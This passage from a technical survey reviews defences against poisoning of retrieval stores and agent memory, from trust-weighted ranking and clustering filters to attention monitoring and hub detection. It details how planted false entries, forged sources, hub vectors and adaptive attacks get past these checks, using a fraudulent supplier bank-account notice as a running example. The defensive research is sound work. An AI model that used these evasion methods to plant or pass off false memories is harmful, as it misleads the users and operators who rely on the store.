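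Patil's remedy, RAGShield, compares the claims themselves. It extracts dollar amounts and percentages from tax documents and checks them against the same figures elsewhere in the collection. It detected all 430 altered passages that Patil made from real US tax authority publications, but Patil chose figures that appeared in at least two places, so each had something to contradict it. When the attacker knew how RAGShield extracted numbers, it detected 69% of attacks, and writing an amount out in words was enough to avoid detection. The false-alarm test used general text with no tax figures, so it is weak evidence of how often RAGShield would flag a genuine update.

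A manifest, which lists the digital fingerprints of approved documents, also has trouble with genuine updates. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that a manifest can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment, even though users may need the amendment.

The same research found a gap that anyone using a graph-based store should check for. LightRAG, the retrieval system it tested, also extracts descriptions of people, objects and relationships from each document. The manifest blocked passages from unlisted documents but was not applied to these descriptions, so wording from an unlisted amendment still reached the model through them in 14 of 16 cases. The descriptions should have inherited the status of their source document.

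### Showing labels to the model

The simplest way to use a label is to put it in the context and rely on the model to use it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes the best-known early version. Its simplest form puts markers around untrusted text, much like those that Pulipaka and colleagues later tested. A stronger variant, datamarking, inserts a marker throughout the text so that the model can recognise every part as outside material.

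Google's researchers later tested spotlighting on Gemini by inserting markers every eight characters in untrusted emails. They concluded in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that it worked mainly by breaking up the words of the injected instruction and, it seems, only secondarily by informing the model about the source. If so, spotlighting should do little against an ordinary false statement, which contains no instruction to break up.

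*Manufactured Confidence* tested an agent with the same false claim, that a user named Alice was an administrator, while varying the wording and stated source. The agent granted access about 80% of the time whether the claim stood alone, came from a user or carried a forged official source. Tentative wording made the claim much less likely to succeed. The agent was responding to how confident the claim sounded, and the stated source gave no protection.

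Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, separated several cues in a more controlled test. They gave four small Qwen3 models a current value, such as the room for a meeting, along with an outdated note that named a different room. Then they varied the note and measured how much more often each model followed it. These are the average effects, in percentage points:

| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
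|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the heading that marks it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Giving it a newer date than the current value | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Giving it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |

The heading clearly helped, but a newer date misled the two larger models most, even though they could read the dates correctly. In the hardest version of the test, the 8B model followed the outdated note every time. These models are far smaller than those behind most commercial agents, and the notes were outdated rather than malicious, so the exact figures may not apply to attacks on those agents.

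The effect of dates complicates label design. The store should record when it wrote an entry and ignore any date given in the text. But Harlow's false notice is newer than the contract, so even an accurate date could make it more persuasive. When Hu and Ramachandran had the conflict resolved before the model saw it, all four models chose correctly almost every time. Taking account numbers only from the supplier register also resolves conflicts over payment details before the model sees them.

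Li and colleagues measured the difference between showing a label and enforcing it. In one version of SAFE-Mem, the model received the entries that the software would normally have withheld, each marked as a mere description. Showing the marked entries instead of withholding them raised the attack success rate from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6 Terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o mini. With no defence, the rates were 26.7% and 49.8%, so visible labels are still worth having. They probably worked better here than in *Manufactured Confidence* because the marker specified how the model could use the entry, whereas a source mentioned in passing leaves that judgement to the model.

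A label should state the entry's permitted use, for example "report only, not for payments". Software should add the label outside the entry's text and remove anything in the text that imitates it. When an action could cause serious harm, the software should also check the label, because a weaker model may fail to follow it.

### Ranking by label

Labels can also affect which entries reach the model. Many systems add a bonus to the similarity scores of entries from trusted sources so that they rank higher. Early measurements showed only a modest benefit. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the bonus reduced the average rate of planted documents in the results from 0.32 to 0.28, and it made the results worse for two of the ten queries. An attacker who could forge a trusted source's label would also receive the bonus.

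Karunanidhi ran the most detailed test, using Aegis and LongMemEval, a set of questions about long conversation histories. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short, false exchanges in a single attempt. In one, the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of the actual 20. The 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the memory. They contained no instructions, and Karunanidhi didn't tune them to the retriever beyond reusing key words from the question.

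Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis also screens every entry before storing it, and in a separate test this screening caught 83% of prompt injections hidden in outside content. But the screening blocked none of the 360 false entries, because a filter can't check whether a plausible statement is true.

The search returned 15 entries per question, and on average 20% of them were false, which means that all three planted entries typically got in. A false entry ranked first for every question. Aegis's trust bonus was supposed to prevent this, and a short calculation shows why it didn't. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

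score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

where w_s and w_t are the weights for similarity and trust. Aegis gives internal entries a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted ones a value of 0. An untrusted entry therefore outranks an internal one when

w_s × (similarity of untrusted entry) > w_s × (similarity of internal entry) + w_t × 0.7

Rearranging this gives the lead in similarity that the untrusted entry needs:

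lead needed = (w_t × 0.7) / w_s

Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, so false entries needed a lead of 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175 to outrank the genuine evidence. They gained a lead of 0.32 by imitating the wording of the questions, so the bonus was too small to stop them. Accuracy with the bonus switched on was 31.7%, statistically no different from 30%.

Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which increased the lead needed to 0.245 / 0.45 = 0.544. False entries now ranked first for only 2% of questions, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. However, the new weights treat genuine untrusted entries in the same way. The following made-up similarities show how:

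| Entry | Similarity | Score, shipped weights | Score, raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry, untrusted | 0.87 | 0.522 | 0.392 |
| Genuine evidence, internal | 0.55 | 0.435 | 0.493 |
| Genuine evidence, untrusted | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Irrelevant note, internal | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.425 |

The shipped weights rank the false entry first. The raised weights rank the genuine internal evidence first, but they also rank an irrelevant internal note above genuine external evidence. If an internal note has a similarity of 0.5, an untrusted entry would need a similarity of 1.044 to outrank it, and cosine similarity can't exceed 1. A memory of about 250 exchanges easily contains 15 internal notes close enough to the query to fill all the places.

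To measure this drawback, Karunanidhi marked the genuine evidence as untrusted and planted nothing false. Accuracy was 85.8% without the trust bonus. With the raised weights, it fell to 4.2%, and the search found no genuine evidence for any of the 120 questions. The model declined to answer in 96% of cases, so it rarely misled anyone, but the memory was almost useless. An attacker could cause this damage by getting genuine material routed through an untrusted channel, and a cautious administrator could cause it by accident.

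All the evidence in this test was untrusted, which is an extreme case. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of a system's evidence came through untrusted channels, it would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Another test had the opposite bias. It marked about 19% of the memory as untrusted, although that material was harmless, and marked none of the evidence. The raised weights increased accuracy from 31.7% to 70%, partly because they also removed irrelevant material.

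Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works, because the lead an attacker can gain is about as large as the ordinary differences in similarity between entries. The experiments tried only two settings, with one retriever and one set of conversations, so this conclusion rests more on the formula than on measurement. An intermediate setting that required a lead just above 0.32 might have done better against these particular entries, but it would have been easy to beat because the attacker hadn't yet tried to increase the lead. Operators can do the same calculation for their own systems, using the similarity scores of a few false entries they write themselves.

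### Capping untrusted entries

Karunanidhi suggests replacing the bonus with a limit on how much of the context untrusted entries may fill. If the context had 15 places, for example, the software could reserve 12 for trusted entries and leave three for untrusted ones. This protects trusted evidence in the same way as taking a fixed number of results from each store. Genuine outside evidence could still be included, because trusted entries couldn't take the three places left for untrusted ones.

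Karunanidhi hadn't built this, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of it. An operator who already divides the results between stores could measure the effect.

The experiment's figures suggest that the size of the cap would matter a great deal. The planted entries filled only three of the 15 places, so a cap of three would have changed only their order. A cap of one would have removed two of them, but a single false entry that closely matches the question might still be enough to mislead the model.

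A cap also doesn't separate true untrusted entries from false ones. If two places were available and an attacker had planted two entries with a similarity of 0.87, those entries would take both places and exclude a genuine email with a similarity of 0.80. Limiting each sender to one place would help until the attacker used several senders.

The right cap on untrusted entries probably depends on the task. An agent about to make a payment doesn't need untrusted entries to find the account number, so its cap can be zero. An agent researching a new supplier may have only outside material, so a strict cap would leave it with little to work from.

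## Finding suspicious clusters among the entries retrieved for a query

An agent researching a new supplier may retrieve ten entries that all have the same untrusted label, and each may look harmless when read alone. The labels can't distinguish the entries, but a defence can still compare them with one another. An attacker who wants the agent to accept a claim when it runs a particular query often plants several entries that make the claim, and these tend to resemble each other more than honest sources do. An unusually tight cluster in the search results, meaning a group of entries whose embeddings lie very close together, is therefore a reason for suspicion.

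### Evidence that planted entries cluster

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, tested this premise on three attacks and three sets of 100 questions, which gave 900 cases. They scaled every embedding to length 1 and measured the distance between embeddings:

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

In 896 of the 900 cases, the planted passages' embeddings were closer to each other on average than to those of the harmless passages. In 862 cases, a clustering program put all the planted passages into a single group.

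Planted passages were closer to one another than harmless ones were. Depending on the attack and question set, the average distance between planted passages was 0.22 to 0.52, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 between harmless ones. The difference was smallest for a version of PoisonedRAG that tunes its text to the retriever.

All three attacks produce their passages in bulk. PoisonedRAG has a language model write several passages supporting the same answer, and POISONCRAFT uses a fixed template. The passages therefore resemble each other partly because of how they are produced, and an attacker who wrote each entry separately might leave a weaker pattern.

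### How GuardRAG works

GuardRAG acts after the search and before the model reads anything.

1. Retrieve twice as many passages as usual, so ten instead of five.
2. If two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, drop the lower-ranked one.
3. Find each remaining passage's distance to its nearest neighbour. Sort these distances, find the largest gap between two consecutive ones, and set the threshold at the middle of that gap.
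4. If the threshold is above 0.702, set it to zero, which prevents any clustering. This cap is 80% of the average distance between harmless passages in a separate sample of 300 queries.
5. Treat each passage as its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the average distance between their members. Stop when no two groups are within the threshold.
6. Score every cluster of three or more passages.
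7. Remove the cluster with the highest score and give the rest to the model. If no cluster has three passages, keep everything.

The score is

suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) / spread

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the query and the cluster's centre, which is the average of its members' embeddings. Spread is the members' average distance from that centre. Large, tight clusters that closely match the query therefore score highest.

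Setting the threshold separately for each query works better than fixing it in advance. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, a fixed threshold of 0.6 removed 83% of planted passages and 24% of harmless ones, while a per-query threshold removed 95% and 10% respectively.

Retrieving more passages ensures that enough unpoisoned ones remain after filtering. Jiao and colleagues planted three poisoned passages per question. Without a defence, Llama-2-13B gave the attacker's answer 76% of the time. Clustering the usual five passages cut this to 8%, but the model answered only 60% of questions correctly. Clustering ten passages cut attack success to 3% and raised accuracy to 86%. Retrieving ten passages without clustering them only reduced attack success to 74%.

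### A ten-passage example

Suppose the attacker posing as Harlow Paper sends four differently worded emails about the new account ending in 9026. A program loads them into the document base, and an agent later asks which account to pay Harlow into. The search returns ten passages, including two copies of the contract with a cosine similarity of 0.99, so GuardRAG drops one copy. These are invented distances for the other nine:

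| Passage | Distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|
| Planted email 1 | 0.30 |
| Planted email 2 | 0.30 |
| Planted email 3 | 0.34 |
| Planted email 4 | 0.36 |
| Delivery note, January | 0.42 |
| Delivery note, February | 0.42 |
| Delivery note, March | 0.45 |
| Harlow's contract, account ends in 4471 | 0.71 |
| Last payment to Harlow, sent to 4471 | 0.71 |

The largest gap is between 0.45 and 0.71, so the threshold is (0.45 + 0.71) / 2 = 0.58, which is below the cap. The planted emails merge into one cluster and the delivery notes into another. If these two clusters are 0.85 apart on average, they stay separate. The contract and the payment record each remain alone. Using natural logarithms, the scores are:

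| Cluster | Relevance | Size | log(size + 1) | Spread | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted emails | 0.80 | 4 | 1.61 | 0.21 | 6.1 |
| Delivery notes | 0.55 | 3 | 1.39 | 0.26 | 2.9 |

GuardRAG removes the four emails. The model receives the contract, the payment record and the delivery notes, in which the only account number is the one ending in 4471.

Without the attack, the threshold would still be 0.58, and the delivery notes would be the only cluster. GuardRAG would remove them, because it doesn't require a cluster to reach a minimum score before removing it. Removing them does no harm here, but it would if the query were about deliveries.

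### Results and adaptive attackers

The main tests used five planted passages per question and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared in the response. Against the standard version of PoisonedRAG, GuardRAG cut attack success from 77–87% to 2–8% with Llama-2-13B, and from 23–40% to 0–8% with GPT-4o. The version of PoisonedRAG tuned to the retriever succeeded more often against GuardRAG, averaging 16% on MS MARCO across six models.

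In these tests, GuardRAG removed at most 10% of the harmless passages, again on MS MARCO. Under the standard attack, it removed 3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, and 6% on Natural Questions. In a separate test with no planted passages, it removed 11.4%, probably because the most suspicious cluster was harmless. Most queries won't be under attack, so operators should also measure how many harmless passages are removed when there is no attack.

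Jiao and colleagues also tested two adaptive attackers. One divided the five passages into two groups with different content, and GuardRAG still reduced attack success from 76% to 6%. It removed 99% of the planted passages even though it can remove only one cluster per query, so the two groups must usually have merged. The test therefore doesn't show how GuardRAG would handle groups that stayed apart. The other attacker used the defence's responses to choose its passages. GuardRAG reduced that attack's success from 77% to 23%, but the model's accuracy was only 64%.

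In one example from the paper, GuardRAG removed genuine passages along with the planted ones. The question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named Montgomery County, and four genuine ones correctly named Lehigh County. The threshold came out at 0.697, just under the cap, and all nine passages merged into one cluster. GuardRAG removed that cluster, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training, but it couldn't answer from training if asked for a supplier's account number.

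### TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses k-means, a clustering method, to divide the retrieved passages into two groups. K-means always produces the chosen number of groups, even when nobody has planted anything, so TrustRAG also checks for overlapping wording. For each pair of passages in a suspicious group, it finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the overlap is low, it keeps the group. The model then writes down information from its training about the question, compares this with the remaining passages and selects which to rely on.

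With Llama-3.1-8B and only one planted passage, 47% to 50% of attacks succeeded against clustering alone, compared with 70% to 81% without a defence. Adding the comparison with the model's knowledge reduced this to between 9% and 18%. When at least 40% of the passages were planted, clustering alone reduced attack success to between 2% and 19%, and using both stages reduced it to between 1% and 8%.

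The comparison works well in these tests partly because the questions are about public facts. Without any retrieved passages, the same model answered 70% of Natural Questions and 75% of MS MARCO correctly. Its training data would not cover a company's internal rules. The model's quality also matters. When Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran TrustRAG with the older Llama-2-7B in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, accuracy on Natural Questions without an attack fell from 59.5% to 36%. Zhou and colleagues had reported a rise from 71% to 82% with Llama-3.1-8B.

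To try to lose fewer honest passages, *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes a passage only if two filters both flag it. The first filter looks for tight clusters. The second uses a language model to extract the people, things, relationships and purpose in each passage and compare them with those in ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand. The model then checks the remaining passages against the question, each other and its own knowledge.

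Si and colleagues compared the two systems on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when 20% or 100% of the passages were planted:

| Question set | No defence, 20% / 100% | TrustRAG, 20% / 100% | SeCon-RAG, 20% / 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57.3% / 96.4% | 19.1% / 3.0% | 18.4% / 10.9% |
| Natural Questions | 52.7% / 88.2% | 10.9% / 0.0% | 4.0% / 1.8% |
| MS MARCO | 40.9% / 88.2% | 9.1% / 6.4% | 9.1% / 0.0% |

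Neither system is consistently better at stopping attacks. When there was no attack, SeCon-RAG was more accurate, scoring 84% on HotpotQA against TrustRAG's 72%, but it needs several extra model calls. Most of SeCon-RAG's protection seems to come from its final check. In a test on Mistral-12B where every passage was planted, attacks on HotpotQA succeeded 8% of the time with the full system, 25% without the two filters and 56% without the final check.

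### Cases where clustering fails

A single planted entry can't form a cluster, so GuardRAG would have missed the attack on the invoice agent, which needed only one email. It would usually miss two planted entries as well, because it ignores clusters of fewer than three. Clustering therefore helps against an attacker who repeats a claim to outnumber the honest sources, but stopping one well-placed entry requires another defence.

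Honest sources can also resemble each other. Several newspapers may print the same press release, and a company may keep five versions of one policy. To simulate this, Jiao and colleagues added extra copies of correct passages to a clean collection. Accuracy stayed at 90%, because GuardRAG dropped most of the copies as near-duplicates and still had the originals. When they added paraphrases instead, these were too different to count as duplicates but similar enough to cluster, so GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the harmless passages and accuracy fell to 72%.

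Agent memory may be an even harder case because normal use fills it with similar entries. An agent that pays Harlow every month will have a series of similar payment records, and a user may mention the same preference many times. Suppose a search returns five records of payments to the account ending in 4471 and one false notice about 9026. If the payment records differ enough to pass the duplicate check, they form the only cluster, so GuardRAG would remove all five and leave the false notice. The papers on GuardRAG, TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG report no tests on agent memory, so nobody appears to have measured how often this would happen.

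An operator can reduce this risk by clustering only entries from outside and unreviewed stores and leaving out curated ones. This won't protect true preferences that the agent recorded itself, so when memory entries form a cluster, it is safer to check where they came from before removing any.

### Signals in the text and the model's attention

Two other methods look for signs of poisoning that don't depend on the distance between passages. GMTP, by Kim and colleagues, checks each passage separately, so it can catch a single planted one. It looks for words that someone inserted to make a passage rank higher:

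1. Find up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) that contribute most to the passage's similarity to the query.
2. Hide each one in turn and have a small language model estimate how likely the original token is in that position.
3. Average the five lowest probabilities. Remove the passage if the result is less than a tenth of the usual average for relevant passages.

Tokens inserted to get a passage retrieved often don't fit their sentence, so they are hard to predict. In the main tests, the average probability was below 0.1% for planted passages and between about 14% and 34% for the others. GMTP removed almost all the planted passages and cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 80% to 3.5%. It also removed some useful passages. On MS MARCO without an attack, a standard measure of search quality fell from 0.17 to between 0.11 and 0.13.

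The method depends on the attacker having tuned the text to the retriever. Kim and colleagues didn't test it on naturally written falsehoods and expect it may miss them. This gap is serious because the retriever in Korn's tests returned such passages for most questions.

D-SCAN, described by Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, monitors the model while it writes its answer. A language model gives each part of its context a certain weight, called attention, when it produces a token. D-SCAN adds up the attention each passage receives, adjusts for the passage's length, and converts the results into shares that sum to 1. One of its main measures is the entropy of these shares:

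H = −(w₁ log w₁ + w₂ log w₂ + ... + wₙ log wₙ)

w₁ is the first passage's share, w₂ is the second's, and so on. If five passages each receive a share of 0.2, H is 1.61. If two planted passages receive 0.4 each and the other three divide the remaining 0.2 equally, H falls to 1.27. A simple classifier combines H with other measures of attention to decide whether the context contains poisoned passages.

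Ren and colleagues replaced two of the five passages for each question with planted ones. D-SCAN's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.93 on three question sets. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned case a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. These results used ten generated answers per question. With one answer, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88. D-SCAN also detected attacks that hadn't changed the answer, so an operator might find planted text before it does harm.

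D-SCAN needs the model's attention weights, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide. The test questions also required the model to combine several passages, but an agent looking up an account number may properly focus on a single record, which D-SCAN could wrongly flag as an attack.

### Comparing the reasoning that each memory leads to

The published results for GuardRAG, TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG, GMTP and D-SCAN cover only question answering. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their defence, *A-MemGuard*, on agents, including the health-record agent that AgentPoison had attacked. A-MemGuard checks what the agent would do if it relied on each memory alone.

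A-MemGuard has the model write out how each retrieved memory bears on the current task. It reduces this reasoning to a short chain of things and relationships, compares the chains, and discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. In the invoice example, the contract and the last payment both lead to the account ending in 4471, while the false notice leads to 9026. A-MemGuard also saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" and makes the agent reconsider if it later proposes a similar plan.

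Against AgentPoison, the defence reduced attack success at the retrieval stage on the health-record agent from 100% to about 2% or less. Final attack success fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retriever. The abstract of *A-MemGuard* (ICML 2026) reports a reduction of over 95%, which describes the retrieval figures better than the final ones. On a question-answering agent, final attack success fell from 28–54% to 18–43%. The health-record agent's accuracy on harmless tasks changed little in two set-ups and fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points in the other two.

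A-MemGuard worked better when the agent retrieved more memories. With two memories, 42% of attacks on the health-record agent caused the final harm, but with eight only 4% did. But Sunil and colleagues found that retrieving more records helped the attacker when the agent had no defence. The extra records help A-MemGuard because it compares them, but only if most of them are not poisoned.

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, tested A-MemGuard against an attacker who could write directly to memory and planted enough consistent records to form the majority. All the attacks on a health-record agent succeeded, with or without the defence. On two other agents, which had competing evidence in their context when they made a decision, A-MemGuard reduced attack success only from 52% to 46% and from 48% to 38%.

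Comparing memories is also impossible when the search returns only one. The adapted version of A-MemGuard that *MemForm* (2026) tested skips the check in that case. An operator should record such entries as unchecked.

A-MemGuard and GuardRAG rely on nearly opposite assumptions. GuardRAG flags entries that agree closely, while A-MemGuard flags the one that disagrees. Given five payment records and one false notice, A-MemGuard would probably remove the notice, and GuardRAG might remove the records. If an attacker had planted five false notices alongside one genuine record, GuardRAG would be more likely to remove the right entries. A-MemGuard would also treat a supplier's first message about a real change of bank as an outlier. Agreement alone can't settle these cases, because it doesn't show who wrote the entries.

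Source labels can supply that information. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks whether retrieved memories share a writer, arrived in a burst or came from overlapping contexts. With two of the models tested, these checks found at least 93% of coordinated attacks, whereas a language model judging entries one at a time found at most 31%. Five similar payment records written by the payment software over five months are therefore much less suspicious than five similar notices that one outside sender submitted overnight. An attacker who controls several accounts could hide a shared writer, but would also have to vary when and how the entries arrived.

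## Flagging unusual embeddings when entries are added

Comparing retrieved entries with each other requires several entries, and the attack on the invoice agent used only one. An operator can also check each entry when it is added, before any search can return it. No user is waiting at that point, so the check can be slower, and an entry that fails never reaches the model. However, the check has to judge the entry without knowing which query the attacker is targeting.

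### Vector length and perplexity

The simplest check measures the length of the entry's embedding. When a retriever ranks entries by q · e alone, doubling every number in an embedding doubles its score, and a length limit can catch text tuned to exploit this. When the retriever uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, an attacker has no reason to make the length unusual. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, and with those, any other length shows that the numbers didn't come straight from the encoder.

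Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log pₙ) / n)

p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A perplexity limit catches garbled text, such as the passages Zhong and colleagues built for their 2023 attack, but it misses false text that is fluent.

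Zhang and colleagues tested both filters against 13 attacks on Natural Questions, using cosine similarity. Neither filter lowered any attack's success rate by more than two percentage points. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, puts the perplexity of typical web text at 20 to 40 and that of technical documentation at 50 to 80, and kept the planted texts in that study below 100. Lowering the perplexity limit enough to catch most of them would probably also block genuine manuals.

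### Distance from the centre and from neighbours

Another check compares an entry with the store's centre, the average of all its embeddings:

distance from centre = 1 − cos(entry, centre)

Flagging entries whose embeddings are far from the centre of the store can catch an entry on a subject the store doesn't normally cover. But if the store covers many subjects, plenty of harmless entries are also far from the centre. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) tested a version that adjusts for the store's spread in each direction. It caught every planted entry but also flagged 96% of the harmless ones.

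Measuring the distance to an entry's nearest neighbours avoids this problem, since a harmless entry on an unusual subject may still have a few others like it. But planted entries have neighbours too. Gowda's version measured the distance to the ten nearest harmless entries. It caught 40% of the entries planted by MINJA and none of those planted by AgentPoison or InjecMEM, an attack that needs only one interaction with the agent.

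In the invoice example, the false notice about Harlow Paper has the embedding (6, 3, 2) and the genuine contract has (6, 2, 3), so their cosine similarity is 48/49, or about 0.98. The notice is therefore closer to the contract than the genuine record of the last payment is, at only 0.76. The attacker designed the notice to turn up whenever the agent looked for Harlow's details, which also placed its embedding among those of the genuine entries.

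Källman and Sjödahl (*Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, 2026) compared isolation checks with classifiers that read the text, using documents for a Swedish public-sector assistant. They scored each method by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged entries that are poisoned). The classifiers scored highest when used alone, with an F1 of 0.592 for prompt injections in government documents. Using the isolation check to choose which entries the classifiers read saved time but caught fewer poisoned entries. The planted texts were prompt injections and hate speech, so the scores don't show how well either method would catch a false account number.

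### Hubs

A hub is an entry that a search returns for unusually many unrelated queries. Some hubs arise naturally because, in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few points end up close to many others. An attacker can also make one, so that a single entry reaches users whatever they ask. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on image search in which one planted hub, built using only 100 queries, was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

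An entry's hub rate is the share of a set of reference queries that would return it. Habler and colleagues give 2% to 5% as normal and 20% to 50% or more for planted hubs, but these figures don't apply to every store. Each query returns k entries, so the average hub rate in a store of N entries is k/N. With k = 10, that is 2% in a store of 500 entries and 0.01% in a store of 100,000, so an operator has to measure what is normal for their own store.

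### An admission gate that counts hits

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, apply the hub rate to each new entry before it becomes searchable.

1. Collect a set of reference queries, mostly real ones.
2. For each query, store the similarity of the entry currently in tenth place.
3. When a new entry arrives, count the queries for which it would beat that tenth place.
4. Divide by the number of queries. If the result is above a threshold, quarantine the entry.

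Here is the count for two planted entries and four invented queries:

| Reference query | Tenth place now | False Harlow notice | Planted hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account does Harlow use? | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| When is the office closed? | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| How do I reset my password? | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Who approves travel? | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The hub would enter the top ten for all four queries, although it never scores very high. The false notice would enter the top ten for only one, as any useful entry about Harlow would. Pathak and Sharma do not intend their gate to stop attacks on a single query.

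The test of the gate used 100,000 documents about finance, medicine and science, and 5,571 reference queries. The threshold was set so that the gate would flag 1% of a separate sample of 5,000 harmless documents. This put the threshold at 0.07% of the reference queries, or about four queries. The attackers built their hubs from different queries.

In the main test, the gate caught every planted hub, whether aimed at all queries or at one topic. It flagged 1.1% of harmless overviews and definitions and 1.2% of random documents. But it flagged 86% of natural hubs, which Pathak and Sharma defined as the 1% of documents that queries return most often. These may well be the entries users rely on most. The hub rate can't separate them from planted hubs, so someone has to check where each flagged hub came from.

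Recall was lower in harder tests:

- The main hubs were embeddings that the researchers computed directly. When they built hubs from actual text, recall averaged 91% over five runs and fell to 79% in the worst.
- With one of five encoders, the gate caught only 58% of hubs aimed at a topic.
- A weaker hub that reached 7% of the queries on its topic got past the gate about two-thirds of the time. This matters less, because the hub also did less damage.

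The gate took about 0.9 of the 29 milliseconds needed to add a document. Computing the embedding took most of that total.

### Cisco's hub detector

Habler and colleagues built their detector at Cisco to scan a whole store, including entries that are already searchable. It runs a mixture of queries and gives each entry more credit for ranking high than for just making the top k. It then measures how far each entry's hub rate lies above the median:

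z = (hub rate − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Chang, Habler and Narajala explain on Cisco's blog that the usual mean and standard deviation fail in a heavily poisoned store because the hubs distort the baseline. Suppose seven entries have 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 60 hits. The mean is 10.7 and the standard deviation is 20.1, so the hub is only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so the hub's z is 38.

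The detector combines this score with other signs. It groups the queries by subject and checks whether an entry's hits are spread evenly across unrelated groups. It also alters the queries slightly to see whether the entry still comes up, and it can count hits within one subject at a time.

In tests on two image collections and a set of financial texts, reviewing the top 0.2% of entries found 90% of the planted hubs, and reviewing the top 0.4% found all of them. In a store of 100,000 entries, that means reviewing 200 and 400 entries respectively. By default, the detector rates everything from the 99th percentile up as high risk, so about 1% of entries will get that rating even if the store is clean.

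The two papers disagree about whether counting by subject helps. Habler and colleagues found that it caught all the targeted hubs that a store-wide scan had missed. Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from it, and when they ran Cisco's detector on their own data, the store-wide scan had already caught everything. They think this is because most encoders place all texts within a fairly narrow range of directions, so a hub for one subject is also retrieved for queries on others. The exception was a self-contained collection of COVID-19 research, for which they had only 50 queries, where a hub could evade both kinds of count. For such an isolated subject, source labels are a better safeguard than a second threshold.

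### The Black-Hole attack

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, describe an attack that makes many small hubs. It exploits the fact that the region around a store's centre is almost empty. If V is the store's total variance, then on average

squared distance from an entry to the centre ≈ V

squared distance between two entries ≈ 2V

With hundreds of dimensions, most distances are close to these averages, so a vector placed at the centre would usually be an entry's nearest neighbour. Because a real store covers many subjects, the attack places vectors near the centre of each of several thousand clusters.

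The planted vectors equalled 1% of the store. On HotpotQA, they appeared in the top ten for 90% to 94% of queries, depending on the encoder, and with the encoder Contriever they filled 77% of the top-ten places. On MS MARCO, they appeared in the top ten for 46% to 72% of queries. But in a store of a million entries, 1% means 10,000 additions, which a limit on new entries per source might stop.

The attacker doesn't need to see the store. In another version, the researchers calculated the centres from public collections of questions, using the same encoder as the target. The planted vectors then filled more than 30% of the top-ten places in 10 of 14 question sets.

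Li and colleagues tried removing hubs by taking sample entries from the store, using them as queries and deleting every entry with more than twice the median number of hits (ignoring entries with none). The table shows the share of top-ten places that planted vectors held before and after:

| Question set | Attacker has the store's embeddings | Attacker uses public questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% → 7% | 93% → 92% |
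| MS MARCO | 55% → 1.5% | 39% → 17% |
| Natural Questions | 53% → 1.6% | 81% → 68% |

The filter fails against the second version because questions and documents tend to occupy different regions, so sample documents rarely come near vectors that the attacker placed among the questions. SeCon-RAG's distance-based filter, which flags vectors too close to a cluster's centre, had the same weakness. It caught 98.3% of the planted vectors in the first version and 13.5% in the second. Reference queries should therefore include real questions from users.

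Pathak and Sharma's gate does use real questions, but they didn't test it on this attack, and it might let many of the vectors through. If 5,571 reference queries are spread evenly over 3,000 clusters, each cluster has about two, so a vector that attracts only its own cluster's queries would stay below the gate's threshold of about four.

Three methods changed the similarity calculation to suppress hubs. The best reduced the planted share to between 2% and 12%, but the search then returned only 59% to 77% of the entries it should have.

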